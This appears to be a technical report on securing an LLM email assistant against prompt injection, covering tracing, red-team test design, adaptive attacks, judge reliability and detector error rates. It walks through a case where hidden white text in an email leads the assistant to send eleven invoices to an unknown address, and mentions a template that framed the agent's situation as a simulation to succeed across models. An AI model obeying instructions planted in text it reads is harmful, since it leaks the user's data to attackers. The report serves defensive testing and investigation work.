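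A better pattern for the email assistant combines several records: text from outside enters the block, and the model then tries to send mail to an address that appears in that text but not in the employee's request or the list of known contacts. Software can check this without judging tone. It would still flag some legitimate requests, such as "reply to whoever she says is handling the order", so the company would need to find out how often that happens before letting the rule stop messages.

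### One user's data in another user's answer

Applications often save time and money by caching and reusing recent results. Zhang and colleagues describe two users who both ask, "What is my recent project status?" If the software looks up cached answers only by the question's wording, the second user may receive the first user's answer.

Logs can expose this if they record the owner of each cached result next to the identity of whoever receives it. Any mismatch is a fault unless the company has marked the result as shared, as it might for a list of public holidays. This check should raise few false alarms because it doesn't require interpreting language.

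Leaks can also happen when a request fails partway and the software retries it on another machine, which may still hold text from someone else's session. The paper suggests recording how long each machine takes to clear old text and how often sessions move between machines. It also suggests planting canaries, which are unique made-up strings. The company could put one in a test employee's mailbox and search the answers everyone else receives for it. A match proves a leak, but finding no match doesn't rule one out, because the leaked text might not include the canary.

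### Runaway tool use

An attacker can also harm a company by giving its agent an excessive amount of work. In one of the paper's example prompts, the attacker asks for ten tasks, ten sub-tasks for each, and a web search for every sub-task, with the process repeated until the agent finds an impossible task. An employee could accidentally cause similar trouble by asking for a five-year financial analysis of every company in a 500-page document.

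The useful records are simple counts: tool calls per request, rounds per request, tokens, cost and the number of calls waiting to run. If the email assistant normally makes three or four tool calls per request, a request that leads to 80 needs review, especially if the assistant keeps repeating nearly the same search, which suggests a loop. A request to find every invoice from last year might also need 80 calls, but with different arguments and new results each time.

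For this threat, the company can act on the record immediately. The software that runs the tools can stop at a fixed number of calls and ask the employee whether to continue. An attacker who stays just under the limit will get through, but each request can do only limited damage. Daily totals per user and per sender would catch some slower attacks.

### A trace for the email assistant

A trace is the linked record of one request. Every event in it carries the same request number, so an investigator can put the events in order even when thousands of employees use the assistant. The design below combines the paper's suggestions with what the email assistant would need.

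| Field | What the software stores | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request number, step and time | One number for the whole request, a step count and a time from a shared clock | To put events in order and notice missing ones |
| Identity | Employee, session and department | To see whose mailbox was at risk |
| Permissions | What the employee could read at that moment, and which login each tool used | To tell a hijacked model from a faulty access rule |
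| Versions | Model requested and model that answered; hashes of the system prompt and tool descriptions; version of the assistant's code | To see whether a recent change opened the hole |
| Request | The employee's exact words, with pasted text kept separate where possible | To judge which actions the employee wanted |
| Emails and documents | Identifier, sender or author, arrival date, search rank, and hashes of the original and of the extracted text | To find the hostile text and every other copy |
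| Model output | Each intermediate answer, with the model's written reasoning if the developer supplies it | To link an action to the text behind it |
| Tool calls | Tool, full arguments, result, and success or failure | To establish exactly what left the company |
| Detector scores | Detector, version, score, threshold and action taken | To learn why nobody got an alert |
| Approval | What the employee saw, what they pressed and how long they took | To see whether the human check worked |
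| Outcome | Message sent, held or refused; the final answer; any later complaint | To find similar cases and confirm the harm |

The entry for emails needs two hashes because the model receives different text from what the employee sees. The assistant's software strips the formatting from an email and passes the words to the model, including any in white type on a white background. If the trace points only to the message in the mailbox, an investigator who opens it will see an innocent note about a delivery.

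A hash can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can rebuild a text from its hash. Attackers may delete a web page, and employees delete emails, so the company has to keep the text itself for a while, in a store with tighter access than the rest of the trace.

### Reconstructing one injected email

Suppose a mail administrator notices that eleven invoices have gone to an address nobody recognises. An investigator searches the tool arguments for that address and finds it in one trace.

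| Step | Event in the trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | An employee asks for a supplier's delivery date, a comparison with the contract and a reply to the supplier |
| 2 | A mailbox search returns three emails; the newest, email C, came from outside that morning; the detector gave it 0.31 against a threshold of 0.50 |
| 3 | The model asks for a mailbox search for "invoice", which returns eleven messages |
| 4 | The model asks for the contract, and the document search returns it |
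| 5 | The model asks to send the supplier a reply; the employee approves after 14 seconds |
| 6 | The model asks to send the eleven invoices to the unknown address; the employee approves after two seconds |

The investigator starts at step 6 and works backwards. The employee asked only for a message to the supplier, so the request doesn't explain the second message. The investigator searches the stored texts for the unknown address and finds that it first appears in email C, in a line of white text. That line also explains the invoice search in step 3, since the employee never mentioned invoices. The attack therefore ran from email C to the invoice search to the second message, while steps 4 and 5 were legitimate.

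The investigator then searches every other trace for email C's hash, its sender and the unknown address. The hash matches only exact copies, so the other two searches are needed in case the attacker reworded the message. The tool arguments show which eleven invoices were involved, which the legal staff need to know. The version fields match the model and system prompt that the red team tested last month, so a gap in the tests is a more likely explanation than a recent change. The two-second approval suggests that the employee didn't read the message.

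The order of events doesn't prove that the white line caused the leak. The team can test whether it did by copying the mailbox and running the request 60 times with the line and 60 times without it. If the invoices go out in nine of the runs with the line and none of the runs without it, the line is very probably the cause.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the backward search. It starts from a tool call that someone already suspects and finds the user request that led to it. It then lists the actions the request permits and uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the text that prompted it. Finally, it traces the unauthorised calls to their origin and reports an injection only if that origin is outside content.

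The researchers tested the program on 600 logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, which they mixed into five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. In about 94% of cases, the program identified the line where the hostile text entered. It also recovered about 90% of the attacks' steps. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, the program found the right line 94% of the time, while two general-purpose agents reading the raw logs, Codex and OpenClaw, found it 70% and 69% of the time.

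A company that rents its model may not get the model's written reasoning from the developer. This matters because accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when Yao and colleagues linked tool calls by time order alone, in another set of 100 attacks. It fell to 64% when they kept the reasoning but had a language model judge each step without the list of permitted actions. A precise record of what the employee asked for and was allowed to do therefore seems at least as valuable as the model's written reasoning.

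These are good results for explaining an attack that someone has already noticed. The experiment doesn't show how often anyone would notice the bad tool call, and it assumes that attackers can't alter the logs. Real attackers may also write less obvious instructions than those in benchmarks.

*AttnTrace* (2025) presents a method for the narrower job of picking out the texts in a prompt that led to a harmful action. Its tests include a healthcare agent with three planted texts in its memory. Neither method can work from hashes alone, which is another reason to keep the text.

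### A common format for traces

A company can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records that software produces, so that different monitoring tools can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the agent's version, the conversation, retrieved documents, tool arguments and results, and evaluation scores.

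The list omits some of the information in the trace above. It requires only an identifier and a relevance score for a retrieved document, and the generative AI fields don't include the document's hash or the user's permissions. The company would have to add fields for these, as well as for the sender and the employee's approval.

The default settings are a bigger problem. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which predates a reorganisation of the project, prompts, outputs and system instructions are recorded only if developers switch them on. The project warns that this text is likely to contain personal data, so the default is sensible for monitoring speed and cost. A security team that keeps it will see model names, token counts and errors, so it could spot a runaway request but couldn't find the malicious instruction behind an attack. The conventions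 also let tools shorten long messages, which could cut off that instruction.

The format may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development", with no official release. A company can reasonably use the names now, but it should record which version it used so that it can still search old traces after a change.

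### Protecting the logs

A complete set of traces contains copies of much of the company's mail, so attackers have reason to target it. Zhang and colleagues call it "secondary leakage" when data escapes through logs, caches and monitoring screens. In their example, a travel agent books a flight correctly, but its log stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks before storage and monitoring who reads the logs.

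Redaction, which means removing or masking sensitive details, reduces the harm from a stolen log but also destroys evidence. If the software deletes every email address, an investigator can't search for an address that received invoices. Replacing each address with a code that depends on a secret key is a compromise. The same address always gets the same code, so searches still work, but anyone with the key can test guesses at the original. An ordinary hash is weaker because anyone can hash likely addresses and look for matches. Redaction software also misses some sensitive details in free text. Attack detectors should run before redaction, in case it removes part of an attack.

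Limiting access preserves more of the evidence. Security staff could search times, versions, tool names and scores freely, but would need a case number and a colleague's approval to read an email's text, and the system would log each time they did. These limits slow an investigation when speed matters most. They also make it harder to search traffic for unreported attacks, for instance by grouping similar requests.

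The same caution applies to software that reads the logs. If an email contains injected instructions, the trace that records it contains them too, and a language model that summarises the trace may follow them. Such a model should have no tools that can send data or change anything.

Keeping records for less time limits how much a thief can take, but also how far back an investigator can look. Suppose the company deletes text after 30 days and keeps the other fields for a year. If someone discovers a poisoned contract after four months, the company can still tell which employees' requests retrieved it, but may not be able to read what the assistant told them. The company could keep text longer for requests that raised an alert or sent data outside the company. Keeping a random 1% of traces would save money but have a 99% chance of losing any given hijacked request.

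Storage is a smaller problem if the logs avoid duplicates. Suppose 2,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, with four rounds per request, and each round adds 20 kilobytes of text. Because the software resends the whole block of text every round, logging each block in full takes 200 kilobytes per request, or 8 gigabytes a day. Storing each piece of text once and pointing to it by its hash takes 80 kilobytes per request, or 3.2 gigabytes a day, which is a little over a terabyte a year. Attachments, fast search and automated reading of the logs would probably cost more than the disk space.

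An intruder, or an agent that can run commands, may try to erase the evidence. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) keep traces in an isolated store where agents can add records but can't read or change old ones. The company can also make tampering visible with a hash chain. For each new record *r*ₙ, the software computes *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. If anyone edits record 500, the hashes computed for it and every later record no longer match the stored values.

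Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate the chain from record 500 onwards. To prevent this, the software can send the latest hash every hour to a system that the log's administrators can't change, such as one that internal audit runs. The chain still can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. Comparing the number of events the assistant sent with the number that reached the store, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would catch some missing events.

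Hash chains also conflict with deletion, because removing an old email from the chain breaks it. The company can avoid this by keeping the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. It should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the text, so that nobody can later confirm a guess about what the email said. To trace copies of an email, the company would need a second hash without the random value, stored outside the chain and deleted on the same schedule as the text.

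## Experiments on testing before release

Traces help a company investigate past attacks. To find weaknesses before release, testers have to attack the application themselves, and their methods can raise the measured attack success rate from near zero to over 90%.

### The parts of a test

A security test of an LLM application has six parts: the attacker's goal, the access the attacker gets, the set of attacks, the rule for success, the number of attempts and the judge (the person, program or model that decides whether each attempt worked). In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. The table shows what the organisers chose for each part and what the company with the email assistant might choose.

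| Part | In the competition | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent take a specified harmful action and, usually, leave no sign of it in the final reply | Send mail to an address the employee didn't choose |
| Access | Control of one piece of outside text, sight of the conversation so far, and knowledge of the exact action to aim for | Control of one email, and knowledge of the tools and defences |
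| Attack set | Whatever participants wrote for 41 scenarios | Known attacks adapted to the mailbox, plus new ones |
| Success | The action takes place and the reply meets up to three criteria | The software receives a "send" call with the wrong address |
| Attempts | About 272,000 | A number fixed before the first run |
| Judge | A program checks the actions; a language model scores the reply from 0 to 10 | A program checks the tool calls |

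The organisers treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because they gave participants more information than most real attackers would have. They didn't test attacks that build up over a long exchange.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try attacks, read the agent's responses and submit only the promising attacks for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues count all tries, which gives rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. The 35% matters more to a company that wants to know whether its own application has a vulnerability.

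Testers also need to record whether the application still completes the user's task during an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the share of users' tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. If the email assistant ignores a hostile instruction but never answers the question about the delivery date, the attacker has still disrupted the employee's work.

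### What a clean result means

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at a 1% success rate, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 1% of the time. If 300 attempts produce no success, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. After *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the rate is close to 3/*n*.

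Even if an assistant resisted all 300 hostile emails in a test, such emails could still have a success rate just under 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have a better than even chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the company would need about 5,840 runs without a failure. It's usually cheaper to make the "send" tool refuse addresses that the employee hasn't confirmed.

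*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of low success rates adding up over repeated attempts. It covers 214,271 attacks on Crucible, a public site where people try to break 30 protected LLM applications, for instance by extracting a secret. Only 1.97% of the attacks worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. They averaged about 32 attempts per challenge, and at that success rate the formula gives 47%. The close match is partly luck, because success rates ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, and users learned from their failures.

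An average rate can also hide the most dangerous attacks. If a team tries 200 attacks and 1% of its runs succeed, each attack may work once in 100 tries, or two of them may work every time while the other 198 never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the two needs to send only one email. Reports should give the rate for each attack as well as the average.

More attempts tend to find more weaknesses, even in strong models. In the competition, the number of successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. A team that stops after 500 attempts because its budget has run out has probably not found every weakness.

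### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Google DeepMind used automated adaptive attacks to test its own model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Software for such attacks typically generates a hostile message, checks the model's response and tries to improve the message. If a revision does worse, the attacker can go back to the original, so a company should run several kinds of attack against each defence and judge the defence by the highest attack success rate.

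Fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence, beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. For another defence, which trains the model to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

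The researchers also varied what the attacker knew. One defence runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attacker's automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this method and 95% of the time with full details. Keeping the method secret would therefore give a company only a little protection, so testers should get a full description of the defences before they start.

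Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power and tested different defences on different benchmarks, so their figures don't show how the defences rank or how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The results are a strong argument against relying on prompts and training alone. They aren't evidence against limiting what the tools can do, such as having a "send" tool refuse unknown addresses, because none of the 12 defences does this.

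### People and programs as attackers

Companies have to decide how much of this testing to automate. Mulla and colleagues found that Crucible users solved 69.5% of challenges with automation and 47.6% by hand.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users chose their own method and the researchers inferred which one from their behaviour. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests or very rapid ones, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A classifier and two language models helped to sort the rest. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts and manual ones eight, so the study partly compares persistent users with people who gave up early. People who can write attack software may also be better attackers regardless of method. More than half of the "automated" cases combined software with manual work, and these succeeded less often than the purely automated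 ones (63.1% against 76.9%).

The choice of challenges also affects the result. Mulla and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, acknowledge that few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. In many Crucible challenges, attackers also learn at once whether they have found the secret, whereas someone who sends a hostile email to a company may never learn what the assistant did with it.

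Nasr and colleagues got the opposite result. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, human attackers succeeded in every case and automated search in 69%. But the human figure combines the results of more than 500 competition participants, so a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. Neither study gave people and programs the same amount of time or money.

The two results are compatible. A single tester probably does better with software that can try hundreds of variations of an attack, while a large group of people will think of attacks that one program misses. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. It took a person to think of the template, but software could have written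 most of the variants.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, and points out that red teams have no standard way to measure success. For the email assistant, a sensible division of work would be for an experienced tester to spend a week looking for new attacks, and for software to then write 50 variants of each promising one and run each variant 20 times.

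Free scanners can do some of the repetitive work of testing. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared four of them, including garak and PyRIT. Garak had more than 20 pairs of attacks and matching checks, and its reports included every prompt, response and verdict. PyRIT used language models both to attack and to score the results. It let users test its scoring model but had no standard report format. The tools may have changed in the two years since, and a list of features doesn't show how many weaknesses a scanner misses.

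A company choosing between garak, PyRIT and promptfoo can compare their missed weaknesses and false alarms on its own application. It could make one test copy of the email assistant with ten known weaknesses, such as a "send" tool that accepts any address, and a second copy with all ten repaired. The share of the ten that a scanner fails to find in the first copy estimates how much it misses. Alarms on the repaired copy may be false, but someone has to read them, because the scanner may have found a real weakness that wasn't among the ten. Each scanner needs several runs because its results will vary.

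### Judges that misgrade attacks

A program can reliably tell whether an email assistant tried to send a message to the wrong address. It's harder to tell whether an answer revealed confidential information by paraphrasing it, and companies often use another language model to judge this. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4% as successful.

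The choice of judge can matter much more than that. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. The people judged about 45% of the responses harmful. Gao's figures imply a success rate of 53% with a classifier trained for this task as the judge, and rates of 36%, 8% and 3% with three small general-purpose language models.

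The judges made different kinds of mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The classifier had 84% precision and 97% recall, so it missed few harmful responses but flagged some harmless ones. The language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

Gao then put a one-sentence refusal in front of harmful responses that the judges had graded correctly. The language models changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, although the harmful text remained. The classifier almost never changed its verdict, but an attack that used its internal parameters succeeded against it in 21 of 30 cases.

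The language models in this experiment had at most about seven billion parameters, and Gao didn't tune the instructions given to them. Two of the three rates for the refusal sentence are based on only 16 and 47 responses. A larger model with better instructions might do far better, but a company should test such a model before relying on it. Nasr and colleagues also found automated graders unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

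Gao suggests correcting for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This fails when attacks rarely work, because precision falls as real successes become rarer. The classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If 1% of attacks on an application worked, the classifier would report a success rate of about 17%, and the correction would lower this only to 14%.

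A better estimate of the true rate is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *r* is the rate the judge reports, *f* is the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags and *s* is its recall. With unrounded figures, this gives the correct 1%. But if the company had measured *f* as 15% instead of 16%, the estimate would double to 2%. When successes are rare, people should read every attempt the judge flags.

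### Checking a judge against people

Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge. If only 1% of attacks in a test work, a judge that labels every attack a failure agrees with people 99% of the time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 89.0% agreement between its judge and people on 600 labelled responses to jailbreak attempts. For the two models easiest to jailbreak, the researchers chose equal numbers of apparent successes and failures to have enough of both to study.

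Published error rates can also use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge on 270 responses and reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Both rates are shares of all 270 responses, and correspond to 26 unsafe responses that the judge missed and ten safe ones that it wrongly flagged. The paper's precision figure implies that about 194 responses were unsafe and 76 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

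Human labels are needed even when automated judges agree. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. The person labelled 494 as successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels. The grader's recall against the person's labels was 69%, which is probably lower than it would be on ordinary cases, because most of the 618 responses were ones on which its repeated votes had split or it had given no verdict. But even when the grader's five votes were unanimous, the person agreed with it on only 63 of 80 responses.

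Suppose the red team makes 5,000 attempts to get salary details out of the email assistant, and a language model judges 100 of them successful. The team could check the model's judgments as follows.

1. Write a labelling rule based on what the answer reveals. An answer that begins with an apology and then gives the salary counts as a leak.

2. Have two people label all 100 flagged answers and a random 300 of the other 4,900. They work separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third person settles disagreements.

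3. Scale up the results. If 80 of the flagged answers are real leaks, precision is 80%. If three of the 300 unflagged answers are leaks, the judge probably missed about 49 among the 4,900, so its recall is about 80/129, or 62%.

4. Work out the uncertainty. Three in 300 is compatible with anything from about ten to 142 missed leaks, so recall could lie between 36% and 89%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the team labels more of the unflagged answers.

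5. Try to fool the judge by adding refusals, disclaimers and friendly remarks to answers that contain real leaks.

6. Fix the judge's model version and instructions, and repeat the check after changing either.

In this example the judge agrees with people on about 98.6% of the 5,000 answers and still misses over a third of the leaks.

### A release check for the email assistant

A release check is a set of rules for deciding which tests a change needs and which results stop it from going live. The company could start with rules like these.

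| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or reasoning setting | The full set, including new adaptive attacks |
| New wording in the system prompt | Normal use, harmless messages, and all attacks that depend on the model's behaviour |
| New tool or wider permissions | A fresh threat model, forged tool calls, and new attacks aimed at that tool |
| New source of text, such as attachments | Attacks planted in that source, and tests of who can read it |
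| New detector or threshold | Harmless messages, and attacks adapted to the detector |
| New model or instructions for the judge | The human-labelled cases, with no need to attack the assistant again |
| No known change | A small set of old attacks every week, in case the supplier has updated the model |

A new model needs the full set of tests because resistance varies so much between versions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran about 2,700 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Resistance can also vary with a model's settings. On Moonshot's Kimi K2, 30% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't.

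A single failure on some tests should block a release. If a junior employee's login can retrieve a directors' file, or the "send" tool accepts a forged command to send to an unconfirmed address, the code is faulty and repeating the test would add nothing. The company should also stop the release if a hostile email gets private messages out even once with all the defences switched on. Anyone can email the assistant, so an attack success rate of one in 300 is too high.

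For less serious harm, the company can decide in advance what risk it will accept. Suppose it will accept at most a 2% chance that an employee can make the assistant print its system prompt, and it tests each attack 300 times. If an attack succeeds once, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 1.6%, so the release passes. If it succeeds twice, the bound is about 2.1% and the release fails, even though the observed rate is 0.7%.

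The team should also block a release if results are missing, if a test crashed, or if nobody has checked the judge that scored the results. It also needs a minimum standard for normal work, since an assistant that refuses every request would pass all the attack tests. If a manager wants to release the assistant anyway, the company should require a named person to accept the risk in writing, with a date for the repair.

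Showing that a new version is worse than the old one takes many more runs. The team needs about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. It should run both versions in the same week with the same attacks, so that a change in the attack set isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

Regression tests need repeated runs from the start, because an attack can fail by chance. Many attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when the organisers reran them on the same model with no fixes. If an attack works half the time, one failed attempt after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Five failures in a row are much stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had no effect.

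The set also becomes too easy over time, because developers train new models against known attacks and the company's own staff may adjust the system prompt until the old tests pass. The team can detect this by running the old attacks with the assistant's extra defences switched off. An attack that still fails can't show whether the defences work, but it can stay in the weekly set because a later model might be vulnerable to it again. The team should also keep some attacks hidden from the developers and report results for old and new attacks separately.

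The model an attack was developed against affects how soon the attack stops being useful as a test. None of the competition's sampled attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A company should therefore develop new tests against the most resistant model it can get, even if its assistant uses a weaker one.

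The organisers have kept renewing their own test this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Few companies could run a competition that often, but the red team could write a handful of new attacks each quarter and add every attack the security team finds in live use.

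## Experiments on detectors: how many attacks they catch and how many false alarms they raise

Release tests will miss some attacks on the email assistant, so the company also needs a detector, which is a rule, classifier or model that flags or blocks suspicious inputs, outputs or actions while people are using the assistant. Several detectors catch over 90% of the attacks in published tests, but they do much worse on kinds of text that were missing from their training. Because real attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms in live use are likely to be false.

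### Four kinds of detector

Fixed rules search a text for known phrases or patterns, such as a run of invisible characters. A small classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags anything above a chosen threshold. The simplest classifiers count words and pairs of words, while others are small language models. A company can also ask a second large language model whether a text looks like an attack. A tool-call check examines the action the assistant is about to take, such as sending mail to an address the employee never mentioned, and ignores the wording of the email.

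| Detector | Where it sits in a request | Delay and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | On each text before the model reads it | Almost none | Miss an attack in different words |
| Small classifier | On each text before the model reads it | Usually a fraction of a second | Flags harmless text that resembles an attack |
| Second language model | On the input, on the answer as the model writes it, or both | An extra model call for each check | Expensive, and an attacker may be able to inject it too |
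| Tool-call check | Between the model's request and the software that carries it out | Almost none for a rule; an extra model call if a model judges | Misses attacks that only change the answer |

Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, timed several of Meta's Llama Guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. On a data-centre graphics card, each check took between 0.17 and 0.42 seconds. If an assistant takes four rounds to answer a request, one check per round would add 0.7 to 1.7 seconds to the employee's wait.

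Each extra text a detector checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of harmless emails and the assistant reads three emails per request, about 3% of harmless requests will set off an alarm. A company comparing detectors should therefore ask whether each false-positive rate is measured per text or per request.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an application handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests (its false-positive rate). It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision (the share of flagged requests that are attacks) is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%. If each alarm takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes 42 people working eight hours a day.

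In general,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, *r* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, *f* matters far more than *r*. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

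Few detectors are that accurate, so companies often add a second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags. If the second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 200 false alarms remain. Precision rises to about 30%, and one or two people can read all the remaining alarms. But the overall catch rate falls from 95% to 85.5%, so 14 or 15 attacks get through each day instead of five.

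The attack rate in this example is invented, and few companies know their real one. With ten attacks a day instead of 100, precision after both stages would be about 4%. The example also assumes that both detectors do as well on live traffic as they did in tests, and that attackers don't adapt to them.

The second stage's 2% false alarm rate is the easiest figure to get wrong, because it has to be measured on harmless requests that the first stage has already flagged, and these are harder to judge than ordinary ones. A detector that flags 2% of ordinary harmless requests might flag 20% of these, and precision would again be only about 4%.

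A company can also run two detectors and block a request if either one flags it. If both have the error rates above and their errors are independent, together they catch 99.75% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless requests. This suits cases where a missed attack would do serious harm and a false alarm would do little.

### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar text

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors and a set of fixed rules. Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors on about 27,000 examples and used the other four as released. The main test had 3,918 texts, 53% of them attacks. A second set had 1,472 harmless texts on subjects such as security and prompt writing. Of these, 872 came from public collections, and the other 600 were written to have the surface features of an attack.

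| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Harmless security-related texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 4% | 0% | 23% |
| Word-count classifier (trained for the test) | 98% | 5% | 41% |
| DistilBERT (trained for the test) | 99% | 2% | 47% |
| DeBERTa (trained for the test) | 99% | 1% | 38% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 86% | 5% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 45% | 80% |
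| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | Under 1% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 6% | 18% |

Some of these rates were calculated from the combined scores that Shire and Kim published. The table isn't a fair ranking, because the three trained detectors learned from data similar to the main test. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard are also meant to do more than detect prompt injection.

DeBERTa did best on the main test, with an F1 score of 0.988 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. But more than half the texts in that test were attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 0.8%.

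Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem of false alarms on security-related texts. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for the three detectors they had trained. None could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the 872 public texts. The lowest average flagging rates at that F1 were between 23% and 28%. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security-related texts a score of 0.9 or more, so these weren't borderline cases.

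Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data removed nearly all the false alarms on the purpose-written texts but left many on the public ones. Shire and Kim didn't test whether harmless training texts closer to the public ones would have worked better. A company that trains a detector should include its own harmless mail in the training data and keep some of that mail back for testing.

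The company's assistant reads contracts, and two of the detectors raised many false alarms on legal writing. The word-count classifier flagged 25% of passages from European human rights cases, but almost no medical text and about 1% of financial text. DistilBERT also flagged an average of 25% of the legal passages, with large differences between training runs. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks written in the vocabulary of computer code.

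The format of a text also matters. Shire and Kim put harmless texts into JSON, which tools often use to return results, buried them in other text, or added an official-looking opening. The three trained detectors wrongly flagged between 78% and 81% of these altered texts. The originals came from the security-related set, so they were already difficult, but a company should still test its detector on text in the exact format its assistant's software produces.

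These experiments are stress tests, and their false-positive rates don't predict the rates on ordinary mail. All the attacks were single messages in English, and none adapted to the detector. The detectors caught most attacks with disguised characters, but the training data contained the same kinds of disguise.

Testers can check how well a detector handles new attacks by leaving a whole dataset or attack type out of its training and then testing it on that. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which the usual method, a random split of the same data, overstated detectors' scores by several points compared with leaving out a whole dataset. In the same work, several production detectors failed on indirect attacks, which are the main danger for the email assistant. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that its detector did well on two benchmarks that weren't in its training data, including one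 with attacks through tools, but the detector's developers ran this test themselves.

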